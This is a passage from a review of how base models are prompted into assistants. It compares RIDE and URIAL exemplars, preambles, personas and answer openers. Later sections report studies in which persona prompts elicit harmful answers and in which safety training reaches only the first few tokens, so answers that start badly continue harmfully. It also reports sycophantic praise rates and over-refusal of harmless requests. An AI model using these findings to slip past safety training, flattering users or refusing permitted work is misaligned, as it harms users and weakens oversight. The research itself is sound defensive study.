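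Oddly, three very different changes all raised helpfulness by about a point and factuality by about half a point. A conversational tone has no obvious way to make a model's facts more accurate. The judge may have scored factuality higher for answers it rated highly overall, as GPT-4 seemed to do in the URIAL experiments. GPT-4o may also have improved the exemplars in ways unrelated to the requested style. For example, several sentences in one original answer, about the taste of durian, begin with a lower-case letter, which any rewrite would probably have fixed. The experiment didn't include a sixth version that GPT-4o had paraphrased in the original style, which would have been a useful control.

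How the team chose the 20 exemplars probably doesn't exaggerate the benefit of restyling. They were chosen because their original versions scored well, which gives those versions a slight advantage. But every average uses the same 50 questions, and the paper gives no margins of error, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

### Why the gains don't add up

If the three styles worked independently, the combined version's gain should equal the sum of the gains from the three single-style versions. The next table shows each other version's value impact minus the original's.

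| Aspect | Three-part | Lengthy | Human-like | Sum of the three | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.93 | +1.34 | +0.98 | +3.25 | +1.43 |
| Factuality | +0.41 | +0.60 | +0.48 | +1.49 | +0.49 |
| Depth | −0.61 | +0.23 | −0.76 | −1.14 | +0.55 |
| Engagement | −1.07 | −0.91 | +1.31 | −0.67 | +1.88 |
| Clarity | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.39 | +0.62 |
| Safety | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
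| Average | 0.00 | +0.19 | +0.36 | +0.55 | +0.84 |

Averaged across the metrics, the separate gains sum to 0.55, but the combined version gained 0.84, so the styles interact. For helpfulness and factuality, the combined version gained far less than the sum and about as much as length alone. Any one style seems to be enough to get the base model to answer properly, and the 5-point scale leaves little room for further gains. But for depth and engagement, the combined version gained much more than the sum. A long list makes an answer less engaging when the tone is neutral, but apparently not when the tone is friendly.

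This makes it hard to say what each style contributes to a finished exemplar. Changing the structure alone brought no gain on average, but the combined version might still be worse without it. The team didn't test this, because they only added styles to the original. They would have had to remove one style at a time from the combined version, for example by keeping the length and tone but writing the list as paragraphs.

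There is also some doubt about how cleanly the rewriting separated style from content. Hua and colleagues describe restyling as an intervention in the sense used in causal inference. If A is the quality of the model's answers and S the style of the exemplar, the effect of style s compared with style s′ is

effect = E[A | do(S = s)] − E[A | do(S = s′)]

Here E is an average, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the style and changes nothing else. The durian exemplar doesn't meet that condition, because its content changes too. The original answer is a single paragraph of about 100 words. The combined version has about 340 and adds that the flesh has the texture of custard and that the aftertaste can be slightly bitter or metallic. It also drops the assistant's statement that it has no personal experience of the fruit. The measured effect therefore includes whatever the model gains from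 a more informative example.

The combined version is most open to this objection because its prompt included an explicit request for extra content. The paper doesn't include the prompts for the three separate styles, so it is hard to tell how much content each one added.

### Choosing a set of exemplars

RIDE's final prompts contain three exemplars, like URIAL's. The team had to choose them from 60 restyled candidates (20 informative answers, and 20 refusals each in two styles), which can form 34,220 different sets of three. Testing every set on 50 questions would have required 1.7 million answers.

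Instead, they ranked the candidates by individual value impact and started from the top. Their algorithm swaps one exemplar at a time for the next candidate down the list and recalculates the value impact of the whole set. It stops trying to replace an exemplar after a fixed number of swaps in a row make the set worse. This saves a lot of computation but can miss a good set whose members look weak individually.

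The search produced three sets:

- **The factuality set** has three informative answers in the combined style, about French press coffee, the environmental effects of mining and the taste of durian.
- **The mixed set** replaces the durian answer with a refusal in the refusal style.
- **The uniform set** is the same as the mixed set, except that its refusal is in the combined style.

To test whether the initial ranking mattered, Hua and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times with 20 exemplars drawn at random from each source. The random factuality sets had an average value impact of 1.21, against 1.32 for the ranked set. The random mixed sets averaged 1.43, against 1.53 for the ranked set. They conclude that ranking is necessary, but a gain of about 0.1 is small next to the 0.84 from restyling a single exemplar. When time is limited, rewriting a few ordinary answers would be more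 useful than looking for exceptional ones.

The random exemplars still went through the search, so this result doesn't show how three restyled answers would do with no selection at all. Another comparison comes close to testing this. A prompt with the two best informative exemplars and the best refusal scored 3.31 on just-eval-instruct with Llama-2-7B, far below the mixed set's 4.16. The team credits the search with the difference, but the paper doesn't state whether those three exemplars had been restyled. If they hadn't, restyling could explain much of the gap.

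### RIDE against URIAL

Hua and colleagues then compared RIDE with URIAL on three base models. Both prompts use the same preamble. Their exemplars also look alike, because the instructions for the combined style gave GPT-4o one finished answer to copy, the turkey-frying exemplar from a version of URIAL. The comparison is therefore mostly between two sets of exemplars in the same style, one written by people and the other by GPT-4o.

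| Model | Benchmark | URIAL | Factuality set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | just-eval-instruct | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | AlpacaEval questions | 3.99 (239 words) | 4.08 (264) | 3.98 (243) |
| Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench | 4.70 | 4.93 | 4.74 |
| Mistral-7B | just-eval-instruct | 4.50 | 4.55 | 4.60 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval questions | 4.34 (197 words) | 4.56 (277) | 4.47 (251) |
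| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.52 |
| OLMo-7B | just-eval-instruct | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| OLMo-7B | AlpacaEval questions | 3.56 (203 words) | 3.62 (209) | 3.60 (192) |
| OLMo-7B | MT-Bench | 3.53 | 3.85 | 3.61 |

MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10, and the other scores range from 1 to 5. The AlpacaEval averages exclude safety, and the figures in brackets are average answer lengths.

Most of the differences are small. Each of the two RIDE sets beat URIAL in seven of the nine comparisons. The factuality set has no refusal, and with it Llama-2-7B scored only 2.81 for safety on just-eval-instruct, compared with 4.42 for URIAL. A user would therefore have to know what kind of question to expect before choosing a set.

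URIAL scored higher than every RIDE set on just-eval-instruct with OLMo-7B. The RIDE prompts were too long for this model's 2,048-token context window, so the team randomly deleted some of the list items in the exemplars. The deletions put RIDE at a disadvantage, but the extra length of its exemplars is also a drawback of the method.

Mistral-7B's whole gain on MT-Bench from using the factuality set instead of URIAL came from writing, roleplay, humanities and science questions, where presentation matters more. Its maths and reasoning scores were the same with both, and its coding and information extraction scores were slightly lower with the factuality set. The Mistral-7B results therefore don't support Hua and colleagues' argument that the three-part structure teaches a model to reason more logically.

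The team also selected MT-Bench questions with definite answers and had a different judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the models' responses. With the factuality set instead of URIAL, the share of correct answers rose from 20% to 27.5% for Llama-2-7B, from 32.5% to 42.5% for Mistral-7B and from 30% to 35% for OLMo-7B. This is the best evidence in the paper that the improvement isn't only a matter of the judge's taste. But judging by the percentages, there were just 20 questions with two turns each, so each model gained only two to four correct answers out of 40.

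### Did quality improve without extra length?

Hua and colleagues claim that RIDE improves answers without making them longer. As evidence, they note that the factuality set had the best AlpacaEval scores for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B but not the longest answers. The longest answers came from another RIDE set, the uniform one, and were less than two words longer on average. But compared with URIAL, the factuality set made Llama-2-7B's answers 10% longer and Mistral-7B's 41% longer.

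For Mistral-7B, this added length probably explains a good part of the gain. Its AlpacaEval average rose by 0.22 points, with the largest increase in depth (0.48) and the smallest in factuality (0.07). With Llama-2-7B and the mixed set, the answers were about as long as URIAL's, and the scores were almost identical on both just-eval-instruct and AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's usual length correction doesn't apply here because it adjusts win rates, and the judge scored each answer separately.

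The OLMo-7B results support the claim better. With the mixed set, its AlpacaEval answers were 11 words shorter than with URIAL and scored 0.04 points higher, and the uniform set produced a similar result. But on just-eval-instruct, the mixed set's shorter answers scored slightly lower than URIAL's, even without counting safety. These results suggest that RIDE can match URIAL at the same length, but there is little evidence that it does better.

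GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the judging, which raises the same problem as the SkillMix exemplars, whose style may have matched the judge's own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that judges prefer their own answers less when another model has rewritten those answers in a different style. Some of the preference remained, so content may also play a part. In the RIDE experiments, GPT-4o judged a base model's imitations of its style rather than its own answers, so any such preference may have been weaker.

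People may also value a human-like tone less than GPT-4o's engagement scores suggest. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured how human a text sounds by comparing its probability after "he said" or "she said" with its probability after "it said". Across five datasets of preferences between answers, the preferred answers sounded less human on average. The only apparent exception was replies to greetings, where the difference was not statistically significant. An answer can be positive without sounding like a person, so this result may be compatible with the chatbot arena's finding that voters like a positive tone.

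In a smaller study by Cheng and colleagues, people compared a chat model with a version trained to sound less human. They preferred the less human version in 40% of cases and the original in 36%, a difference too small to show a clear preference. Some found the original friendly and engaging, while others found it wordy or disliked its pretence of having feelings. The average engagement score in RIDE can't show this kind of disagreement.

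### Later tests of single styles

No later study appears to have repeated RIDE's style-by-style test with exemplars on newer base models, but several have changed one style at a time by other methods. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave eight aligned models one-word style instructions such as "friendly" or "professional". They also controlled for length, which RIDE did not. For each message, they calculated the average length of the model's neutral answers and asked for about that many words in every style.

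The styles still affected each other. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to be friendly, a judge considered its answer more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of comparisons. Across all models, the win rate was at least 10 percentage points away from an even split in 59% of the pairings between a requested style and another quality. Friendliness and politeness tended to rise together, as did expertise and informativeness. So longer exemplars probably don't fully explain the interactions in RIDE.

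A change of style can also remove content. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that asking instruction-tuned models for a professional tone made their answers 12–20% less comprehensive. Shortening an answer has similar side effects. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes making short training answers by cutting longer ones off at the end of a sentence. This kept the opening, where the answer commits to a position, and removed the later questions and qualifications, but the fine-tuned model's answers didn't become shorter.

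The strongest test of tone used questions with checkable answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the answers in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five aligned models on the results. The warm models made 7.43 percentage points more errors on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the difference only to 6.99 points.

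When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on a cold, direct version of the same answers, the models were about as accurate as before or better, so fine-tuning in general didn't cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. In RIDE, by contrast, the human-like tone raised the factuality scores that GPT-4o gave as judge. Both results can be correct, because a base model has more to gain from any well-written example. The warm training answers also went beyond a conversational tone by expressing empathy and validating the user's feelings. But because RIDE's factuality scores are a judge's opinion, they can't rule out a similar loss of accuracy.

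*LittleLearner* (2026) tested a 5-billion-parameter chat model on maths problems with checkable answers, keeping the example questions the same and varying only the style of the solutions. Solutions in natural prose, averaging 374 characters, gave better results than a prompt without examples. Terse equations, averaging 99 characters, gave worse results, as did every other format. The model adjusted the length of its answers to match the examples, but that alone didn't make it more accurate. None of the formats enabled it to solve problems beyond the school level its training had covered.

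## The preamble that describes the assistant

The preamble that URIAL and RIDE share describes the document the base model is continuing and how the assistant in it behaves. Without exemplars, this preamble seems to make a small base model's answers friendlier and somewhat safer, but hardly more helpful. With exemplars, a preamble made no clear difference on a general benchmark, which doesn't test safety, however.

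### How a description changes the continuation

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a common view of base models, in which the model averages over the characters who might be writing the text:

P(next words | text) = Σ P(c | text) · P(next words | c, text)

The sum runs over the possible characters c. If the text makes it more likely that the writer is a helpful assistant, a helpful answer also becomes more likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly say in *The Persona Selection Model* that a prompted base model still only predicts text, but its most probable continuations are now helpful answers.

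A preamble that describes the assistant can make a direct answer much more likely by itself and still add very little to exemplars. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an assistant answers a question directly 90% of the time and any other writer does so 20% of the time. If a bare question leaves a 10% chance that the next writer is an assistant, the chance of a direct answer is 27%. A preamble that raises the 10% to 40% brings the chance of a direct answer to 48%. Three exemplars without a preamble might raise the 10% to 95%, for an 87% chance of a direct answer. Adding the preamble to them might raise the 95% to 97%, which would bring the chance of a direct answer to only 88%.

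A preamble describes the document, explains which heading comes before a query and which before an answer, and states rules for the answers. URIAL's preamble, for example, opens by presenting the text as a list of conversations with an AI assistant. A few complete exchanges, used as exemplars, also show what the document is and where each turn begins, but they can only illustrate rules, and three exemplars can't illustrate many.

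Marking turns also helps a base model stop at the end of its answer. Lin and colleagues used their headings partly so that the model would start and finish its answers in the right places. Without a recognisable end, it may go on to write the user's next question.

### Anthropic's helpful, honest and harmless prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI developer Anthropic used an early prompt of this kind to turn base models into assistants. It contains 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all. Two members of the team wrote them without much planning, before the team had built any tests. "Human:" and "Assistant:" mark the turns, and the model ends an answer by writing "Human:".

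The full text, *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, posted by jareddk, opens with a short description of the assistant as helpful, polite, honest and emotionally aware. In it, the assistant adds caveats when it is unsure but "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful".

The conversations are much less formal than URIAL's exemplars. The assistant often replies in a sentence or two, and it may ask what the user means before it answers. When a user asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant first recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is "a bit hazy". The user has no internet access, so the assistant gives its best recollection and asks the user to check the facts.

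The prompt's opening describes a considerate assistant but doesn't forbid harmful content, and none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Models with this prompt still often avoided harmful behaviour, which Askell and colleagues attribute to the "personality" that the prompt gave them.

The prompt's effect depended on the size of the model, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the text to be continued was itself toxic, the reduction was greater in larger models. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. Larger models seem better at inferring from the context what kind of character to continue.

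These experiments don't separate the effect of the description from that of the conversations. A version with only one conversation did slightly worse with human raters, which suggests that the conversations mattered. A prompt made of TruthfulQA examples improved scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, far more than the general prompt did.

URIAL's preamble comes from the Llama-2-chat system prompt, which Meta wrote for a model it had already trained as an assistant. The preamble addresses the assistant as "you", as an instruction would, while Anthropic's description refers to it in the third person. To a base model, both are text at the start of a document, and neither team tested which wording works better.

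### Training the prompt into the model

A 4,600-word prompt uses up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. The training minimises

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus such as the pre-training data, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The original model reads the prompt followed by the text and gives probabilities for each next token. The new model reads the text alone, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities are close to the original's. KL is the same divergence that Lin and colleagues used to compare base and aligned models.

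Fine-tuning directly on the prompt has a different effect from distillation. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it picks up the counting pattern if the text contains one. Similarly, fine-tuning on the 14 conversations makes such conversations more probable, whereas distillation trains the model to write as though they were in its context.

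Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, but not all. When people compared the two, they preferred the model with the full prompt about 53% of the time, so distillation may have lost a little quality. Distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt shrank considerably when the team also gave both trained models a short prompt.

### What the preamble adds to exemplars

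In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, the EPFL team tested Mistral-7B-v0.2 with all eight subsets of URIAL's three exemplars, each with and without the preamble, which they call the rules. The preamble made no significant difference on either turn of MT-Bench, but first-turn scores rose with the number of exemplars.

This is good evidence that exemplars matter more than the preamble for ordinary questions, but it has little bearing on safety rules, because the preamble that the EPFL team printed contains none. It introduces the conversations, explains the headings, lists tasks the assistant is good at and asks for thorough, well-structured answers. MT-Bench has no harmful requests either, and the team names safety as a subject for further work. There was also little room for improvement, because the base model already scores well without exemplars when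 it uses URIAL's decoding settings.

The team repeated the test on the instruct version of the same model.

| Prompt | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 7.92 | 7.18 | 7.55 |
| Preamble only | 7.80 | 7.15 | 7.48 |
| Preamble and one exemplar | 7.54 | 6.82 | 7.18 |
| Preamble and two exemplars | 7.70 | 6.84 | 7.27 |
| Full URIAL | 7.58 | 6.48 | 7.21 |

The preamble alone lowered the average score by 0.07 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.09 across three runs, so the loss could be chance, although the EPFL team concludes that the preamble weakens the model. The exemplars lowered the score more, especially on the second turn. An aligned model already acts as an assistant, so describing one to it probably changes little.

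A small base model can gain more from a preamble. Hua and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the URIAL preamble without exemplars, and it averaged 2.98 on just-eval-instruct, compared with 4.15 with the full prompt. Lin and colleagues had tested the same model with only the headings, and it averaged 2.90. The two teams used different judges, so the small difference between these two averages means little. Comparing each reduced prompt with the full prompt under the same judge is more informative.

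| Aspect | Shortfall with headings only | Shortfall with preamble only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Safety | 2.72 | 2.18 | 0.54 |
| Helpfulness | 1.17 | 1.04 | 0.13 |
| Depth | 1.19 | 1.07 | 0.12 |
| Clarity | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Factuality | 1.02 | 1.19 | −0.17 |
| Average | 1.43 | 1.17 | 0.26 |

By this rough measure, the preamble closed more than half of the gap in engagement and a fifth of the gap in safety, but very little of the other gaps. Its instructions cover both detail and an engaging tone, but only the tone changed much. Llama-2-7B evidently has to be given a detailed example answer before it writes one. The comparison across judges is too loose for the smaller differences to carry much weight.

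The safety rules may work better in stronger base models. With the preamble and RIDE's factuality set, which contains no refusal, OLMo-7B scored 1.79 for safety, Llama-2-7B 2.81 and Mistral-7B 4.13. With similar rules, Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 in Lin and colleagues' one-exemplar test.

However, neither team ran the same exemplars without the safety rules, so the stronger models might have refused harmful requests anyway, as Anthropic's larger models often did. Settling this would require deleting only the safety rules, keeping the informative exemplars and repeating the test on base models of several sizes. The test should also include harmless requests, because safety instructions can make a model refuse those too.

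### Where the assistant persona comes from

Research on personas helps explain why a short description can affect a base model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring these characteristics makes the speaker's text easier to predict, so pre-training favors learning many personas. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

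In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this persona in the internal states of three aligned models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, had it answer the same 240 questions in every role, and averaged its activations for each role. The main direction of variation among these averages ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the models' default assistant was close to the consultant end. The team defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the other roles.

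To test whether base models already have such a direction, the team took the axis from aligned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models then completed sentences such as "My job is to". With the axis added, they more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. They also more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. The axis therefore had a related meaning before post-training, although in the base models it was associated with helpful people rather than with an AI.

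Some persona traits form very early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four personas from a model that had seen about 0.22% of its pre-training text. Those directions could still change the behaviour of the finished instruct model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that post-trained models can detect when they are reading their own output, but base models can't. It attributes this to the post-trained models recognising the Assistant character. A preamble can probably get a base model to write as a helpful speaker it learned from human text, but that speaker will lack some of what post-training gives the Assistant.

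### How easily context moves it

Even in aligned models, a description of another character can displace the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues used prompts that assigned the three models a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests alone. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much rarer.

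Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing. They drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message strongly predicted the model's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but only weakly predicted the change from the previous turn (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

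In at least one model, a one-line role description seems to add a character to the Assistant rather than replace it completely. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied Gemma-3-4B-IT with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of them active at once. They compared the default assistant with four roles, each assigned in a single line: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role. By contrast, characters in stories the model wrote mostly lacked the features associated with the Assistant.

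Danilov and colleagues also found features that make the model write as an immersed, often theatrical character. One was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples, but in 23% of samples where the user expressed stress. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns.

Training can change an assistant's persona even when the training text contains no rules for the assistant or examples of its answers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant.

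These results come mostly from aligned models, and a base model with URIAL has no post-training to keep it in the role. If the latest message affects a base model as much, a preamble at the top of a long conversation may lose its influence as the user changes the subject or the mood. None of these studies measured how far URIAL's preamble moves a base model along the Assistant Axis, or whether describing a consultant or a tutor would move it further than describing an AI assistant.

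## Openers that affirm the request

An opener is the first thing the assistant writes, while a preamble describes the assistant before it has written anything. Opening with a greeting or an agreement makes a base model more likely to answer instead of digressing. There is much less evidence that a friendly opener improves the answer itself, and at least one developer has told its models to avoid some kinds of friendly opener. First words also matter for safety, because aligned models usually refuse in their opening words or not at all.

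### How the first words affect the rest

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on the question and on everything the model has already written. If c is the opener and y is the rest of the answer to a question x, then

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

The first factor is the chance that the model begins with that opener, and the second is the chance that it then continues in a particular way. After a bare question, a base model can begin in many ways, some of which, such as asking a second question, lead away from an answer. Few of these remain likely after "Thank you for asking! The", because people who thank someone for a question usually go on to answer it, and "The" has already begun a statement. Lin and colleagues report that base models write fluent answers after this prefix alone. Exemplars that open with a greeting or "Absolutely"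 presumably also help, by making such an opener more likely.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* measured both factors on maths problems. Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of them without help. When the researchers started each answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it solved 78%, slightly more than a version trained with reinforcement learning (75%). In a separate training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text. Much of the training's benefit therefore came from getting the model to start its answers well.

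The effect of starting an answer with "Okay" depends more on the training data than on the word's meaning. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo-3's pre-training data. The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Answers that started with "Chicken" were then correct 37.2% of the time, up from 2.4% with the unedited data. This nearly matched the 38.3% for answers that started with "Okay". An opener probably helps only if it often comes before the right kind of text in the training data. That would explain why the team found no effective opener for Llama-3.1-8B.

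"Okay" also has to come early to raise accuracy. Accuracy was 69–71% when the researchers inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph, 38% without it, and 23–30% when they inserted it at later paragraphs.

The first word of an answer can affect it long after the model has written that word. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took solutions by three reasoning models, changed only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens and let the models continue. For the smallest model on grade-school maths, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. In short solutions, changing "To" or "First" to "Okay" lengthened the remaining reasoning from 48 tokens to 510.

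The text after the first token was identical, so it can't explain the whole effect. A model can also use earlier tokens directly, through a mechanism called attention. Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first token at the positions where the choice of that token most affected the model's predictions. The difference in length between answers starting with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51–96%. These models had learned to write long solutions, and a greeting in an ordinary chat answer may have a weaker effect.

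### How much an opener adds to quality

A friendly opener may make answers more engaging but not more helpful, judging by the exemplars that Hua and colleagues ranked before any restyling. The French press answer, which ranked best for helpfulness and clarity, starts with "1. Heat Water", while the list of bands, which ranked best for engagement, starts with "Sure, here are some related artists".

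| Exemplar | Helpfulness | Clarity | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| French press steps, no opener | 0.52 | 0.85 | −0.70 |
| List of bands, opening with "Sure" | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The two exemplars hardly differ in helpfulness and clarity, so going straight to the steps brought no clear advantage either. The large difference in engagement may not come from the opener alone, because the list of bands also has a friendly last line and a different subject. In the exemplar with the highest value impact on factuality, the assistant first says that it can't look up how to refuse cookies from a particular website, then gives general advice. An exemplar can evidently improve answers without promising to do what the user asks.

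Some experiments have varied only the opener, though mostly on questions with checkable answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), starting answers with "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of three comparisons. Supplying the first token of the correct answer raised accuracy by 13 to 21 points. A plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points, so the gain came from information about the answer, not just from narrowing the model's options.

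*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) similarly found no clear benefit from starting the answer with a fixed 19-token reminder. Accuracy on 107 questions was 2.45 points lower with the reminder, with an uncertainty interval from −8.76 to +3.97. The test covered only one phrase, and the interval includes a small gain.

Like "Absolutely", these generic phrases commit the model to answering but contain no part of the answer, so they do little for a model that would have answered anyway. "Okay" helped Olmo-3-7B much more because it led to a different kind of reasoning. Phrases in which the model checks its work appeared in 97% of the answers with the "Okay" opening, but in only 5% of those that began with "To". Extra length alone doesn't explain the gain, since some other openers produced answers about twice as long that were less accurate than answers with no fixed opener.

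Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on restyled example answers. The test would involve deleting the greetings and "Absolutely" from the three URIAL answers and leaving everything else, including the preamble, unchanged. The choice of judge would matter, because judges disagree about affirmative tone. A useful first measure would be how often the base model answers the question at all, because that is where an opener is most likely to help.

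### Developers' rules against praise

The aligned models that inspired URIAL's style often opened with "Great question" or "Thank you for reaching out!" Anthropic later told its own models to avoid both habits. *System Prompts*, Anthropic's page of instructions for its Claude apps, includes a rule that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, should not start a response by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. Instead, Claude "skips the flattery and responds directly".

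*Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) traces this rule to the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 and suggests that Anthropic was reacting to a mistake by OpenAI. In April 2025, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, or overly flattering and agreeable. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that this violated OpenAI's own specification for its models. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals.

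The rule against praise is missing from the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both released later in 2025. Anthropic may have trained these models to avoid praise, which would make the instruction unnecessary. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* describes other instructions that disappeared for this reason.

The rule on thanks had a different purpose. An earlier prompt, quoted in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), told Claude never to thank a person "merely for reaching out", in a passage about not encouraging people to rely too much on Claude. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic dropped the rule from the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. That prompt does tell Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", on the grounds that such words sound disingenuous.

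None of these rules forbids a short agreement such as "Absolutely" before a list of energy sources. The rules come without test results, so they show what one developer wants, not whether answers improve. Still, exemplar writers have good reason to leave out compliments. A compliment on the question gives the user no information, and a base model that copies it will praise weak questions as well as good ones.

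Current models still praise users too much on some subjects. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on moral questions but only 1.3% of its responses on economics. On moral questions, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures include praise anywhere in the response, and most of the praise was for the user's conclusions. Preference models used in training may encourage this, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists excessive agreement with the user among their biases.

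### Refusals also depend on the first words

Safety training relies on the same conditioning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made two base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with typical refusals. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the resulting answers harmful.

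| First words supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the response with a few words of refusal made the base models nearly as safe as their aligned versions. Qi and colleagues explain that the models learned in pre-training that text which begins as a refusal normally continues as one. An apology alone worked less well than one followed by "but I cannot", probably because people often apologize and then go on to help.

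Alignment training appears to use this shortcut. On harmful answers, the predictions of the aligned and base models differed far more in the first few tokens than later. If h is a harmful answer to request x and h₁ is its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, and the usual training methods do little to reduce the second. People who write example refusals don't begin with harmful advice and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the first word almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no penalty for continuing one. An answer that doesn't open with a refusal may therefore go on to include harmful content.

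Opening with a refusal can also make a model refuse too often. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that an apologetic opening made Olmo-3-7B refuse harmless requests too, including one about stopping a Python process. With the "Okay" opening that had helped with maths, the model refused more selectively because it first reasoned about the request, and only 0.2% of its responses to unsafe requests were harmful. So a word that sounds like agreement isn't necessarily unsafe, and its effect depends on the text the model associates with it.

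In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the first token as a defence. They collect an aligned model's refusals, record how often each first token occurs, and choose the first token of every new answer according to those frequencies. The model writes the rest normally. They fix only one token because longer openings restrict harmless answers too much. In their sample, every refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I", which can also begin a helpful answer.

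### Making refusals work beyond the opening

One remedy is to train a model to recover from a bad start. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary requests with answers the model had given before this training. When an answer had already begun badly, the share of harmful results fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

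They also looked for a way to protect the first tokens when someone later fine-tunes an aligned model for another purpose. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token in the training answers counts equally. Their method multiplies the influence of token t by
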